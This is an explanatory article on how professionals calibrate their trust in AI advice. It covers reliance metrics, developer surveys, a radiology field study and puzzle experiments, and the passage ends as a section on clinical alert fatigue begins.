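# Why professionals distrust AI outputs they cannot verify, and how their trust can be matched to the AI's reliability

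## What does it mean to trust an AI's advice the right amount?

Doctors, lawyers, judges, social workers and programmers increasingly work with AI systems that recommend an answer and leave the final decision to a person. That person has to decide how much weight to give the recommendation. Psychologists and engineers studied the same problem decades ago with autopilots and factory controllers. They use the term *trust calibration* for how closely a person's trust matches what the system can do on the task at hand.

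Suppose a radiologist reads a chest scan and finds nothing that needs follow-up, but the hospital's AI software has marked a small spot in the left lung without giving a reason. The radiologist looks again and still thinks the spot is an ordinary blood vessel. Researchers have observed this kind of disagreement in real hospital departments. Reporting the spot may send a healthy patient for more scans or a biopsy, but dismissing it may leave a cancer untreated.

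Most of the field's vocabulary applies to this one scan. *Opacity* is the radiologist's practical inability to see why the software marked this spot. *Verification cost* is the time, effort and expertise needed to find out whether the mark is right, through a second reader, a repeat scan or a needle biopsy. If the radiologist signs a report that leaves the spot out, that recorded departure from the AI's recommendation is an *override*. If the spot turns out to be cancer, the override was *underreliance*, the rejection of advice that was right. Reporting a harmless blood vessel because of the mark would have been *overreliance*, the acceptance of advice that was wrong. *Appropriate reliance* means accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice, case by case. These last three labels depend on what the spot really is, so nobody in the reading room can apply them at the time, and even a careful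 and defensible override can later be classed as underreliance.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an act

Researchers usually take their definition of trust from *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that drew on studies of pilots, plant operators and ordinary human relationships. The review defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person has something to lose. For AI advice, trust is the belief that an output will be good enough to act on. *Reliance* is acting on the output, which an observer can record.

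Lee and See describe trust as an attitude. Beliefs about a system shape this attitude, which then shapes an intention to act. Many things can keep that intention from becoming an action. For example, a radiologist who trusts the software may skip it because forty scans are waiting. People may also follow advice from someone they don't trust. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank customer who doesn't trust the adviser but concludes that following the advice is still the best option.

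People's stated trust in an AI is loosely related to whether they follow its advice. In an experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of their own reliance on an AI correlated with how often they followed its advice at r = 0.425. That accounts for about 18% of the variation in behavior, so a survey in which most lawyers express distrust of AI is fairly weak evidence about what those lawyers do when given an AI draft.

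Being generally ready to trust is also different from being gullible. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency toward automation caught 53.4% of an automated system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, while people who scored low caught 18.7%. Lee and See tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at both raising and lowering their trust appropriately.

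Lee and See distinguish three bases for trust in a system: how well it has performed, how it works, and what its designers built it to do. When the software doesn't explain how it arrived at a mark, the radiologist has to rely mostly on its track record, and trust with a single basis tends to be volatile.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust in a system and the system's capabilities. They call trust that exceeds those capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. Having little trust in a bad tool is therefore good calibration rather than distrust in their sense.

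A person's trust can match a system's average reliability and still be wrong for individual cases. Suppose the radiologist's software is right about 90% of the large spots it marks and 60% of the small ones, and that it marks equal numbers of each. A radiologist who expects it to be right 75% of the time, whatever the size, is correct on average but trusts the marks on small spots too much and those on large spots too little. Lee and See use the term *resolution* for how much trust changes when a system's capability changes. When resolution is poor, as it is here, a large difference in capability produces little or no difference in trust.

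*Specificity* describes which functions and situations a person's trust applies to. Trust has high functional specificity when a person judges each of a system's functions separately. A radiologist, for example, might believe the software on lung spots and ignore it on rib fractures. Temporal specificity means that trust changes with the moment or situation, for instance when the patient moved during the scan or the vendor has just updated the model. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, applies the same idea to lawyers. Under American legal ethics guidance, lawyers should verify AI output in proportion to the tool and the task. To do that, they need to know where each tool is strong and weak, but Williams finds that they have no adequate body of evidence to learn this from.

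It is hard to tell whether trust matches capability, because the two have no common unit. Schemmer and colleagues asked participants to rate their trust in an AI from 1 to 7, and one group averaged 4.45. It isn't obvious whether that is too much trust in a system that is right half the time. This is one reason why much of the research instead counts the advice people accept and reject.

### Misuse and disuse

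Parasuraman and Riley (1997) supplied the older terms for the two failures, *misuse* and *disuse*. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead people to stop monitoring it or to make biased decisions. In one of Lee and See's examples, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation. Lee and See's example is the paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost part of the benefit.

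According to Parasuraman and Riley, false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and they often occur because designers ignore how rare the condition is when they set the alarm's threshold. Suppose 10 scans in 1,000 show cancer, and the software marks 9 of those 10 along with 10% of the 990 healthy scans. Then 99 of its 108 marks are false. Although the software catches nine cancers in ten, a radiologist who finds that eleven marks in twelve are false will be tempted to stop looking at them.

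Psychologists also have names for the tendencies behind these failures. *Automation bias* is giving an automated system's output too much weight, and so repeating its errors and missing what it misses. *Automation neglect* is giving an AI's output too little weight compared with one's own information. *Algorithm aversion* is preferring human judgment to an algorithm that performs better, especially after seeing the algorithm make a mistake.

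### Why people often cannot just check

Trusting an AI's advice the right amount matters mainly because checking it takes work. In a lot of professional work, someone could find the right answer, but nobody will put in the effort for every output. Williams gives the example of a lawyer, who can catch an invented court citation by looking it up in a legal database. An important precedent that the AI left out is much harder to catch, because nothing in the draft shows that it is missing. The lawyer can find it only by redoing the research that the tool was supposed to save.

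Professionals can check a prediction only later, and sometimes never. A radiologist may learn in six months whether a spot has grown. A judge who jails a defendant before trial because of a high risk score never learns whether that defendant would have committed a crime if released.

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that personal and moral questions may have no single objectively correct answer. Overreliance and underreliance on advice about such questions have no clear meaning, because both are measured against a known right answer.

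Doubting or checking an AI's answer is also different from relying on it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on plausible but false chatbot answers and points out that people may suspect an answer and use it anyway, or check it and miss the error. Nearly all of the 18 studies in its table measured reliance, while two examined skepticism and six examined verification. If a study records only the final choice, researchers can't tell whether someone who accepted a false answer checked it and missed the error or never checked it.

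### Measuring reliance

When the advice is a number, researchers often use the *weight of advice*:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{initial estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial estimate}}$$

If the radiologist first puts the chance of cancer at 10%, the software estimates 50%, and the radiologist settles on 20%, the radiologist has moved 10 of the 40 points toward the advice, a weight of 0.25. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. The weight is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate. It also doesn't account for whether the advice is accurate, so 0.25 might reflect automation neglect toward a good system or too much trust in a bad one.

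For advice that a person can only take or leave, the simplest measures are two rates. The overreliance rate is the share of wrong recommendations that a person accepts, and the underreliance rate is the share of right recommendations that a person rejects. Here are two professionals who each receive the same 100 recommendations on yes-or-no questions, 80 right and 20 wrong:

| | Person A | Person B |
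|---|---|---|
| Recommendations accepted | 60 | 60 |
| Right ones accepted | 56 of 80 (70%) | 48 of 80 (60%) |
| Wrong ones accepted (overreliance rate) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Right ones rejected (underreliance rate) | 24 of 80 (30%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
| Final decisions that are right | 72 | 56 |

Person A has *discrimination*, the ability to tell right advice from wrong. Person B accepts right and wrong advice at exactly the same rate, which is no better than accepting the same share of advice at random. A manager who looked only at the top row would miss this difference and think the two were equally trusting.

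Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, worked out how the amount of advice people accept and their skill at choosing it combine. If the AI is right a share *p* of the time and a person with no discrimination accepts a share *a* of its advice, the expected share of right decisions is

$$a\,p + (1-a)(1-p)$$

which here gives 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56, person B's result. The best anyone could do while accepting 60 of these recommendations is 80 right decisions, by accepting only right ones. That is no better than accepting all 100 without reading them. So person A, who is fairly good at spotting bad advice, gets 72 decisions right and would have got 80 by agreeing with everything. Discrimination helps, but person A rejects too much for it to pay off on a plain count.

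Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to describe how people pick out faint signals from noise, separates the two ingredients. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies it to accepting and rejecting AI recommendations. Let *H* be the share of right recommendations that a person accepts and *F* the share of wrong ones. Then

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(H) + \Phi^{-1}(F)\right]$$

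where Φ⁻¹ turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. The first quantity, *d′*, measures discrimination. The second, *c*, measures the general tendency to accept (negative values) or reject (positive values). Person A has a *d′* of about 1.37 and a *c* of 0.16. Person B has a *d′* of zero and a *c* of −0.25.

### What general skepticism does

Suppose a hospital or law firm warns both people that AI makes mistakes, and they become more suspicious of all its advice. Person B now accepts 30% of the advice instead of 60%, made up of 24 right recommendations and 6 wrong ones. The overreliance rate has halved, so the warning would look successful in a study that measured only that rate. But discrimination is still zero, and Person B's right decisions have dropped from 56 to 38.

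Person A does better but also makes fewer right decisions after the warning. If the warning cuts acceptance of wrong advice from 20% to 10% and Person A's ability to tell right advice from wrong (*d′*) stays the same, acceptance of right advice falls from 70% to about 53%, and right decisions fall from 72 to about 61. Suspicion alone lowers both acceptance rates. To accept more right advice and less wrong advice, a person needs new information about which outputs are wrong.

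Being stricter can still be correct when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes overreliance as a threshold too lenient for the stakes and reflexive suspicion as one too strict. Its formula for the best threshold depends on how common errors are and how bad each kind of mistake is. If both mistakes are equally bad, person A should accept more recommendations. With a threshold that let through half of the wrong ones, person A would also accept about 73 of the 80 right ones and make about 83 right decisions, more than the AI alone. Person A's actual pattern is about the best possible if accepting a wrong recommendation is five times as bad as rejecting a right one, which may well be true for a drug dose.

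The kind of errors an AI makes also limits how well people can tell its correct advice from its incorrect advice. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which have a pattern that people can learn, from random errors, which have none. If all the errors are random and nobody can detect them, judging case by case doesn't improve accuracy. The most accurate policy is then to always follow the AI if it is more accurate than the person on average, and never to follow it if it is less accurate.

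### Two ratios for changing one's mind

Acceptance rates have a flaw. If the radiologist had already noticed the spot and meant to report it, "accepting" the mark shows no reliance at all. Schemmer and colleagues therefore have people answer once before they see the advice and once after, and count only the cases where the first answer and the advice differ. Their two ratios are

$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{switches to right advice}}{\text{cases where the person was first wrong and the advice right}}$$

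$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{right answers kept despite wrong advice}}{\text{cases where the person was first right and the advice wrong}}$$

Both run from 0 to 1, and a perfect judge of advice would score 1 on each.

Schemmer and colleagues tried this on people who had to say whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with AI advice that was right on half of the 16 reviews. In the group that saw the advice without any explanation, relative AI reliance was 29.59% and relative self-reliance was 71.87%. The researchers took the second figure as a sign that participants could recognize wrong advice to a high degree. That seems too favorable, because keeping a right answer 71.87% of the time means giving it up 28.13% of the time. When participants disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer about 30% of the time when it was right and about 28% of the time when it was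 wrong, much like person B but with a stricter threshold for switching.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), an experiment with advice from large language models, uses a third measure. It divides the rate of switching to right advice by the rate of switching to wrong advice, so a value of 1 means people don't distinguish between the two. By this measure, the hotel-review group scores roughly 1.05, an estimate based on group averages.

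### Researchers count different things

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, searched the literature since 2018 and found 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance by what people did. They sort the definitions into three camps. Ten studies take a "traditional" view and look only at whether the final decision follows right advice and departs from wrong advice. Ten use the two ratios from Schemmer and colleagues. Two take a "dominance" view, which asks whether the AI's influence helped or harmed. The same event can get three different labels:

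| First answer, advice, final answer | Traditional | Schemmer and colleagues | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong, wrong, wrong | overreliance | not counted | detrimental reliance |
| wrong, right, right | appropriate reliance | correct AI reliance | beneficial over-reliance |
| right, wrong, right | appropriate reliance | correct self-reliance | beneficial self-reliance |
| right, right, right | appropriate reliance | not counted | beneficial reliance |

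In the second row, a person who corrects a mistake thanks to the AI has relied appropriately under one definition and "over-relied" under another. Schoeffer and colleagues instead apply the terms to totals, so a person underrelies if they accept a smaller share of the advice than the share that is right. By that standard, A and B underrely equally and neither overrelies, even though B accepted 12 wrong recommendations.

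An intervention can seem to work on one measure but not on another. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that adding explanations raised an appropriate-reliance score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%), and the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped anyone tell right advice from wrong. A pooled score like this can rise because people accept more advice, as long as most of the advice is right.

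Of the 22 studies in the review, 16 report plain accuracy, which can hide just as much. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) describes an experiment in which people working with different AI designs reached similar accuracy, but those who received recommendations demanded less evidence before deciding, even when they had expertise in the subject.

Raees and Papangelis also found that 13 studies measured overreliance and only 8 measured underreliance, so an intervention that merely makes people suspicious has a good chance of looking like an improvement. Of the 22 studies, 20 used novices, mostly paid online workers, on tasks such as spotting fake reviews or naming birds. We mostly can't tell from these experiments how far the novices' habits carry over to a radiologist with twenty years of practice.

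## How many professionals distrust AI outputs, and does it show in their work?

Most of the detailed figures on professionals' trust in AI come from software developers. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, surveys them every year and has asked about AI since 2023. Its *2025 Developer Survey* (2025) found that 46% of respondents distrusted the accuracy of AI tools and 33% trusted it, while 84% used the tools or planned to. Its *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) reported that more than 87% had some level of trust in AI's outputs. Most of that increase probably comes from a new survey question rather than from developers changing their minds.

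### Two surveys, two questions

In 2025, respondents rated their trust in the accuracy of AI tools. 3.1% highly trusted it, 29.6% somewhat trusted it, 26.1% somewhat distrusted it and 19.6% highly distrusted it. The rest presumably gave a neutral answer. In 2026, Stack Overflow instead asked how much people trusted AI output as part of their workflow, and 14,304 people chose between these answers:

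| Answer in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| Do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

The 87% includes everyone who trusts AI with something. More than half of them said they trust the output when they can easily verify it, but a developer who acts only after checking may have very little trust in the output itself. Without that group and those who trust AI only with low-risk tasks, the figure is 23%. A cautious developer could have chosen "somewhat distrust" in 2025 and the first answer in the table in 2026 without changing their mind.

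Developers' general attitude to AI tools hardly changed between the two surveys. About 60% were favorable in 2025 and 62% in 2026, and the unfavorable share rose from 20.4% to 21.5%. It therefore seems unlikely that trust nearly tripled over the same period.

The people answering changed too. About 17% of respondents in 2026 use no AI tools, but only 0.5% of those who answered the trust question said they were unsure or did not use AI, so most non-users apparently skipped the question or never saw it. According to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026), Stack Overflow also reworded its question about use and stopped asking whether respondents were developers by profession. The 84% from 2025 includes the 5% of respondents who only planned to use AI. Excluding them, use rose from about 79% to 83%, which is a small change given that the two questions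 were worded differently.

The fall in trust before that is more believable. Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025) put distrust at 31% in 2024 and 46% in 2025. The company's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) cautions, in a passage on students, that a neutral option introduced in 2025 redistributed the answers. But a neutral option should draw people away from both sides, so it could help explain why fewer people said they trusted AI, but not why the share who said they distrusted it rose by 15 percentage points.

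None of these samples is random. Stack Overflow recruits mainly through its own website, blog and email list, so frequent visitors are more likely to respond. The company also sells what it describes as trusted human knowledge, and its chief executive presented the 2025 results as a reason to want such knowledge. Still, the results were similar in a separate 2025 survey by the team behind Solidity, a programming language for blockchain contracts. Of the 1,095 developers who responded, 88% used AI tools at least monthly and 45% expressed distrust in the output.

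### "Almost right, but not quite"

Stack Overflow also asked developers in 2025 which problems they had with AI tools, and let them pick several. The most common choice, at 66%, was "AI solutions that are almost right, but not quite." Another 45% chose the extra time that debugging AI-generated code takes. Only 16% said it was hard to understand how or why the code works. That low share may be particular to programming, where people can read the output line by line even if they can't see how the AI arrived at it, while a radiologist looking at an unexplained mark has nothing comparable to read.

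AI code that is nearly right takes up developers' time because it passes the quick checks. Plainly broken code won't run, so the developer throws it away within a minute. Waters (2026), in *Developers Lean on AI More, But Report Growing Doubts About Accuracy*, describes outputs that look plausible, compile and still waste time. TechSpot's *Developers increasingly embrace AI tools* adds that near-misses can hide logic errors that take hours to untangle, especially when junior developers accept suggestions too readily. Suppose an AI writes a function that calculates interest correctly for every month except February in a leap year. A developer who tries it on March will see the right number and move on, and would catch the mistake only by thinking to test that February.

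The 66% is the share of people who have this problem, not the share of answers that have it, so a developer who sees one near-miss in fifty answers could tick the same box as one who sees them all day. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) muddles the result by giving 45% for near-misses and presenting the 66% as the share of developers who spend more time fixing them. The company's press release also reports that three quarters of users said they don't trust AI answers. In fact, 75% said that, in a future where AI can do most coding, they would still ask a person for help *when* they don't trust the AI's answer, which nearly anyone might say.

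In the survey's 2026 results, nearly 59% of respondents gave a reason for deliberately avoiding AI at work or in their studies (Antipov, 2026, *Программисты подсели на ИИ, но верить ему по-прежнему боятся*). The most common reason, at 17.1%, was fear of losing their skills or training their own replacement, so not all reluctance to use AI comes from doubts about its accuracy.

### Scientists and other workers

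Scientists also worry about reliability. Anthropic (2025), which makes the Claude models, used an AI system to interview 1,250 professionals, 125 of them scientists. According to Aigazine's *Anthropic's AI Interviewer Studies 1,250 Workers Across Industries*, 79% of the scientists cited concerns about the reliability of AI output, and 27% cited technical limits. Most used AI only for literature reviews and help with code. Yet 91% wanted future systems that could generate hypotheses and design experiments, which suggests that they objected to how well AI performed at the time rather than to its use in research. Even if Anthropic had picked the 125 scientists at random, the 79% figure would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

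Developers' and scientists' distrust of AI is a poor guide to that of doctors and lawyers. A developer can often run a piece of code and see within seconds whether it does roughly the right thing, while a radiologist may wait months to learn whether a reading was right. Developers also use AI much more than most people. Chalfant (2026), in *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*, reports a study by Gallup and two nonprofit groups in which 28% of US employees used AI at least weekly. In 2025, 65% of Stack Overflow's respondents already did.

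### Do people who distrust AI check it?

Developers say they want to be able to check AI answers. In the 2026 survey, 79% called it important or very important that an AI cite its sources when it answers a technical question, and another 14% called it somewhat important. People can value a citation without ever opening it, so the combined 93% doesn't show how users verify AI output, though Stack Overflow presents it that way. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) offers a little evidence on behavior, reporting that 16% of people said they now visit the site more often to check the source of AI answers. That figure misses anyone who checks in the documentation or by running tests instead. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026), which covers a survey of almost 900 users designed with OpenAI, also describes developers checking what they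 learn from AI against older online resources.

Many people in the wider workforce say they don't always check AI output. Resume Now, which sells a résumé builder, surveyed more than 1,000 employed US adults for its *AI Oversight Gap Report*, and 35% said they rarely or only occasionally review AI output before using it. In Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education*, 66% of employees had used AI output at work without evaluating it, and 56% had made mistakes in their work because of AI. The consulting firm KPMG Australia helps fund this line of research through a partnership with the University of Melbourne that funds Lockey's position, as Lockey and Gillespie disclose in *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work*.

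People sound far more careful when asked about AI in general. Human Resources Director's *Less than 1 in 5 workers trust AI without human oversight* reports a Connext Global survey of 1,000 US adults who use AI at work. Only 17% said that AI can run on its own with minimal human involvement, while 70% thought reliable AI needs either light review or dedicated oversight. Resume Now got a similar result in August 2026. Nearly all workers said they rely on human judgment before they turn to technology, according to Human Resources Director's *No AI takeover* (2026). Yet Resume Now also found that a third of workers seldom look over what the AI wrote.

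These figures only partly support a charge of hypocrisy. If the Connext and Resume Now samples were alike, the 70% who want review and the 35% who seldom do it could overlap by as little as 5% of workers, so nearly all the people who seldom check could be people who see no need to. The Melbourne figure is stronger evidence, since 66% and 70% would have to overlap by at least 36% of workers. But that 66% includes people who once sent an AI meeting summary without reading it, as well as people who never read AI outputs before using them. To measure the gap, researchers would have to ask the same people about both trust and checking for the same task.

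Someone who distrusts AI might also fail to check its output because it is hard to tell when the checking is finished. Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering quoted in *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (Wilkins, 2026), points out that people usually know when something they are creating is done, but it is less obvious when to stop verifying. The checker doesn't know whether there is an error, where it is or what it would look like. Even someone who believes that one answer in ten is wrong doesn't know which one, so they still have all ten to check.

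### Why people use tools they distrust

Some people who distrust AI may not use it, but others do. In the 2025 Stack Overflow survey, about 79% used AI tools and 46% distrusted their accuracy. Assuming the same people answered both questions, at least 24% of respondents must have used AI tools while distrusting them, even if every non-user also distrusted them. By the same arithmetic, at least a third of the Solidity developers used AI every month and distrusted it.

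That can make good sense. Suppose a task takes a time *T* by hand, the AI gets it right with probability *p*, and prompting the AI and checking its answer takes a time *c*. If a wrong answer means starting over by hand, the expected time with AI is *c* + (1 − *p*)*T*, so using it saves time whenever

$$c < p\,T$$

A developer can be right to distrust an AI and still have good reason to use it every day. Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand, and the developer expects the AI to get it wrong four times in ten. If prompting and checking take 10 minutes, the expected time with the AI is 10 + 0.4 × 60 = 34 minutes, so using it saves time. If prompting and checking take 40 minutes, the expected time is 64 minutes, so using the AI wastes time even though it is just as accurate. This assumes that checking catches every error. Near-misses take longer to check, and more of them get through.

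Developers' use of AI roughly fits this picture. In 2026, 67% used it to generate code in areas they already knew and 61% to debug, but only 20% used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot the production systems that customers depend on. Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026) reports that about 75% of respondents found AI useful for implementation and 35% for communication. The company, which sells training to programmers, suggests that this is partly because developers can compile and test code but can't test an email to a client. Some developers have less choice about using AI, as TechSpot mentions that in some cases managers push their teams to use the tools.

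### Is the distrust deserved?

Opinion surveys can't show whether professionals' trust matches the AI's reliability, because they don't record how often the AI was right on the respondents' own work. In a 2025 survey, 56% of developers in India trusted AI tools, compared with 28% in the United States and 22% in Germany. Many of them were using the same few models, since 81% of all respondents had worked with OpenAI's GPT models. Indian developers may give AI easier tasks, or people in different countries may use the word "trust" differently. The survey doesn't show which country's developers judge the AI's reliability more accurately.

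In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, experienced developers were barely more likely than respondents overall to highly distrust AI's accuracy (20% against 19.6%), although Stack Overflow called them the most cautious. This difference is too small to suggest that people who know more trust AI less. The respondents were also judging the tools of June 2025, and distrust that was well founded then could be underreliance on a newer model.

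The surveys also don't show whether distrust changes what people do. In the experiment described earlier, stated reliance was only loosely related to actual reliance, and people may not know their own habits well. In Anthropic's interviews, according to Aigazine, people didn't always realize how much they relied on AI to complete whole tasks.

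## What do professionals do with an AI result they cannot explain?

In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) observed how 40 radiologists in three departments of a large US teaching hospital responded to AI results. Over ten months from January 2019, the researchers took notes on more than 1,000 cases. The chest radiologists were looking for lung cancer and the breast radiologists for breast cancer. The pediatric radiologists were estimating how mature a child's bones were, which helps doctors decide whether to treat delayed growth with hormones.

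Each department used a neural network that had done well in published tests. The radiologist first formed a judgment and then opened the AI's result, which came without an explanation. In all three departments, most of the AI results the researchers saw differed from the radiologist's view. Only the chest radiologists regularly changed their minds, even though attitudes to AI were similar across the departments and junior and senior radiologists used the tools in much the same way.

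| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | CT scan in thin slices | Mammogram with eight views | One X-ray of the hand |
| AI result | Circle around a possible nodule | Shape on possible cancer | Age in years and months |
| Most common disagreement | Extra marks | Extra marks | A different age |
| Radiologist's next step | Examined the marked tissue in several ways | Glanced at the mark | Looked at the same X-ray again |
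| Effect on the diagnosis | Often changed it | Rarely changed it | Rarely changed it |

### Lung scans

The hardest part of reading a chest scan is finding the nodules, small lumps that may be cancer. A nodule looks like a small white circle, and a scan can contain hundreds of others that are normal tissue or bone. To tell them apart, a radiologist scrolls through the neighboring slices, where a blood vessel continues but a nodule ends abruptly. Changing the contrast also helps. Old scans are useful too, because a nodule that hasn't grown in five years is probably harmless.

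When the AI circled something they had passed over, the chest radiologists repeated these steps at that spot. In one case, three unexpected marks puzzled a radiologist the study calls Dr. T. He examined all three, rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. Dr. F looked at two other marks and quickly recognized them as normal bone. Radiologists who rejected a mark after examining it felt more confident in their final report.

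Lebovitz and colleagues call these steps *AI interrogation practices*, meaning the things experts do to relate an AI's claim to their own knowledge. The name is a little misleading, because nobody interrogated the AI. Dr. T could tell from the scan alone whether the three marked spots looked like nodules, but he never learned why the software had marked them.

The chest radiologists came to depend on this step. When the AI's results failed to load one afternoon, Dr. V messaged and then phoned a technician, worked on another case while she waited, and only reluctantly wrote her report without them.

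### Mammograms

The breast radiologists each saw more than 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on each, so one more minute per patient would have added more than an hour and a half to their day. When the AI marked extra spots, they usually glanced at the tissue and dismissed the marks as false alarms, often because they had already judged the spots to be harmless scarring or calcium.

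Sometimes the AI didn't mark a spot that worried the radiologist, and this didn't change the diagnosis either. Dr. I said that a radiologist couldn't skip a biopsy just because the software treated the spot as normal. In one case, a radiologist called a patient back for more images of a spot the AI had not marked, and a colleague then judged it benign. Following the AI might have spared that patient a second visit, though only the patient's later health could show whether the benign reading was right.

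Time pressure is probably only part of the explanation. The breast radiologists had more trouble deciding whether abnormalities were cancer than finding them. A mark shows where to look, which is what chest radiologists most needed help with. It helps much less when a radiologist has already seen the spot and can't decide what it is. Dr. H said the tool "just points an area out and leaves you to figure it out."

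### "11 years 8 months"

The pediatric radiologists estimated bone age by comparing an X-ray of the child's hand with a textbook that has one reference picture for each year of age. The AI gave results such as "11 years 8 months." Dr. D said that if someone asked her how she knew the exact age, she would have no answer.

In one case Dr. D put a boy's bone age between 8 and 9, and the AI put it close to 10. She went back to the same X-ray and textbook to find out why, found nothing new, and kept her own estimate. She and a colleague also wondered whether the software was using the wrist bones, which they would have objected to, but they had no way to tell. A tool that highlights the parts of the X-ray behind a result existed for this algorithm, but the hospital hadn't installed it.

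The disagreements may have mattered less than the radiologists thought. In published tests, the tool's result of "normal" or "abnormal" matched that of pediatric radiologists in over 95% of cases. The normal range covers a span of ages, so two estimates a year apart can still lead to the same result. Lebovitz and colleagues report how often the age estimates differed, but not how often the difference would have changed the result.

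### When do experts check?

Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that three things made the radiologists more likely to examine an AI result closely: enough time, other good ways to examine the evidence, and a belief that the tool could settle some of their doubts. The chest radiologists could turn to hundreds of images, contrast settings and old scans. They also thought the tool caught things they missed, and Dr. F called it "worth the extra time." The breast radiologists were short of time and saw the tool as one more chore. The pediatric radiologists had only one image.

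Three departments are too few to show which of these conditions matters most. Belief in the tool could also result from checking it. Chest radiologists who had seen a mark turn out to be a real nodule had a reason to look at the next one, while the breast radiologists had spent years looking at marks they judged worthless. If most of those marks were false alarms, the breast radiologists' low opinion of their tool was accurate.

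The researchers had no long-term patient outcomes, so they couldn't tell which judgments were right. When the chest radiologists changed their minds, they might have caught cancers, added false alarms, or both. The study also covers only one well-funded hospital and the tools it had in 2019. Lebovitz and colleagues suspect that hospitals with fewer resources would check AI results less.

The study divides unexamined use of AI into blind acceptance and blind dismissal. Nearly all its examples from the breast and pediatric departments are dismissals, so it offers little evidence about why experts would accept an answer they can't explain.

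### Explaining an answer instead of checking it

Laboratory experiments offer some evidence on acceptance. di Prisco and Dello Russo (2026), in *Sensemaking and AI*, gave people four number puzzles and studied how they reacted to an AI suggestion that broke the pattern they expected. ("Sensemaking" is the management researchers' term for how people fit surprising information into what they already believe.) People could solve the first three puzzles with numbers that kept rising. The researchers then told half of the participants that their third answer was wrong, whatever they had written. The fourth puzzle was:

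$$4,\quad 12,\quad \_,\quad 28,\quad \_$$

The obvious answer is 20 and 36, adding 8 each time. The AI suggested 40 and 36, and participants read that it had been right 70% of the time in earlier tests. Its suggestion does fit a rule in which the first and last numbers add up to the middle one, as do the second and fourth. But the rule is hard to spot, and nobody who worked without the AI gave that answer.

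Of the 93 people who saw the suggestion in the first experiment, 27 accepted it, and only 3 of those 27 could explain it. The other 24 accepted it even though the researchers had warned that an unexplained answer would earn only half the bonus. The odds of accepting were about three times as high among people who had just heard that their previous answer was wrong. These figures exclude another 39 people who were offered the suggestion but never clicked to see it. Including them, about 20% accepted it.

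In the second experiment, 50 students thought aloud while they worked, and 11 of them accepted the AI's answer. After seeing it, 7 of those 11 spent all their remaining time trying to work out why it might be right instead of looking for their own solution. di Prisco and Dello Russo call this "problematization pivoting." They class six students as having accepted the answer without engaging with it, but five of the six had searched for an explanation and failed to find one. "Blind" is therefore a poor description of most of these students, because they put real effort into trying to justify the AI's answer.

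That effort can make people's answers worse. In the third experiment, all 163 participants heard that their third answer was wrong. One group then got a deliberately incorrect AI suggestion of 48 and 36. Only 65% of this group gave an answer that fitted some pattern, compared with about 90% of people who got no suggestion. The group with the suggestion also took longer, 118 seconds on average against 75.

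Dr. T and these puzzle solvers both took an unexplained result seriously enough to investigate it. But Dr. T looked for a nodule, while the puzzle solvers looked for a reason the AI could be right. Finding such a reason is weak evidence that the AI is right, because a clever person can usually find one for a wrong answer too.

Dr. D also looked for the AI's reasons, and she kept her own answer. Perhaps years of practice had made her surer of it, and nobody had just told her that she was wrong. The experiments used number puzzles with a few dollars at stake, which are very different from hospital work, so they show that this kind of mistake happens but not how common it is among experts.

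### Alert fatigue

The breast radiologists' habit of dismissing marks resembles what hospitals call *alert fatigue*, the tendency of clinicians to stop responding to computer warnings when they get too many. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested whether this happens because clinicians have too much information to sort through or because they get used to a particular alert. The data came from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at health centers in and around New York City between 2010 and mid-2013. The alerts, which included vaccine reminders and warnings about drug interactions, used fixed rules rather than machine learning.

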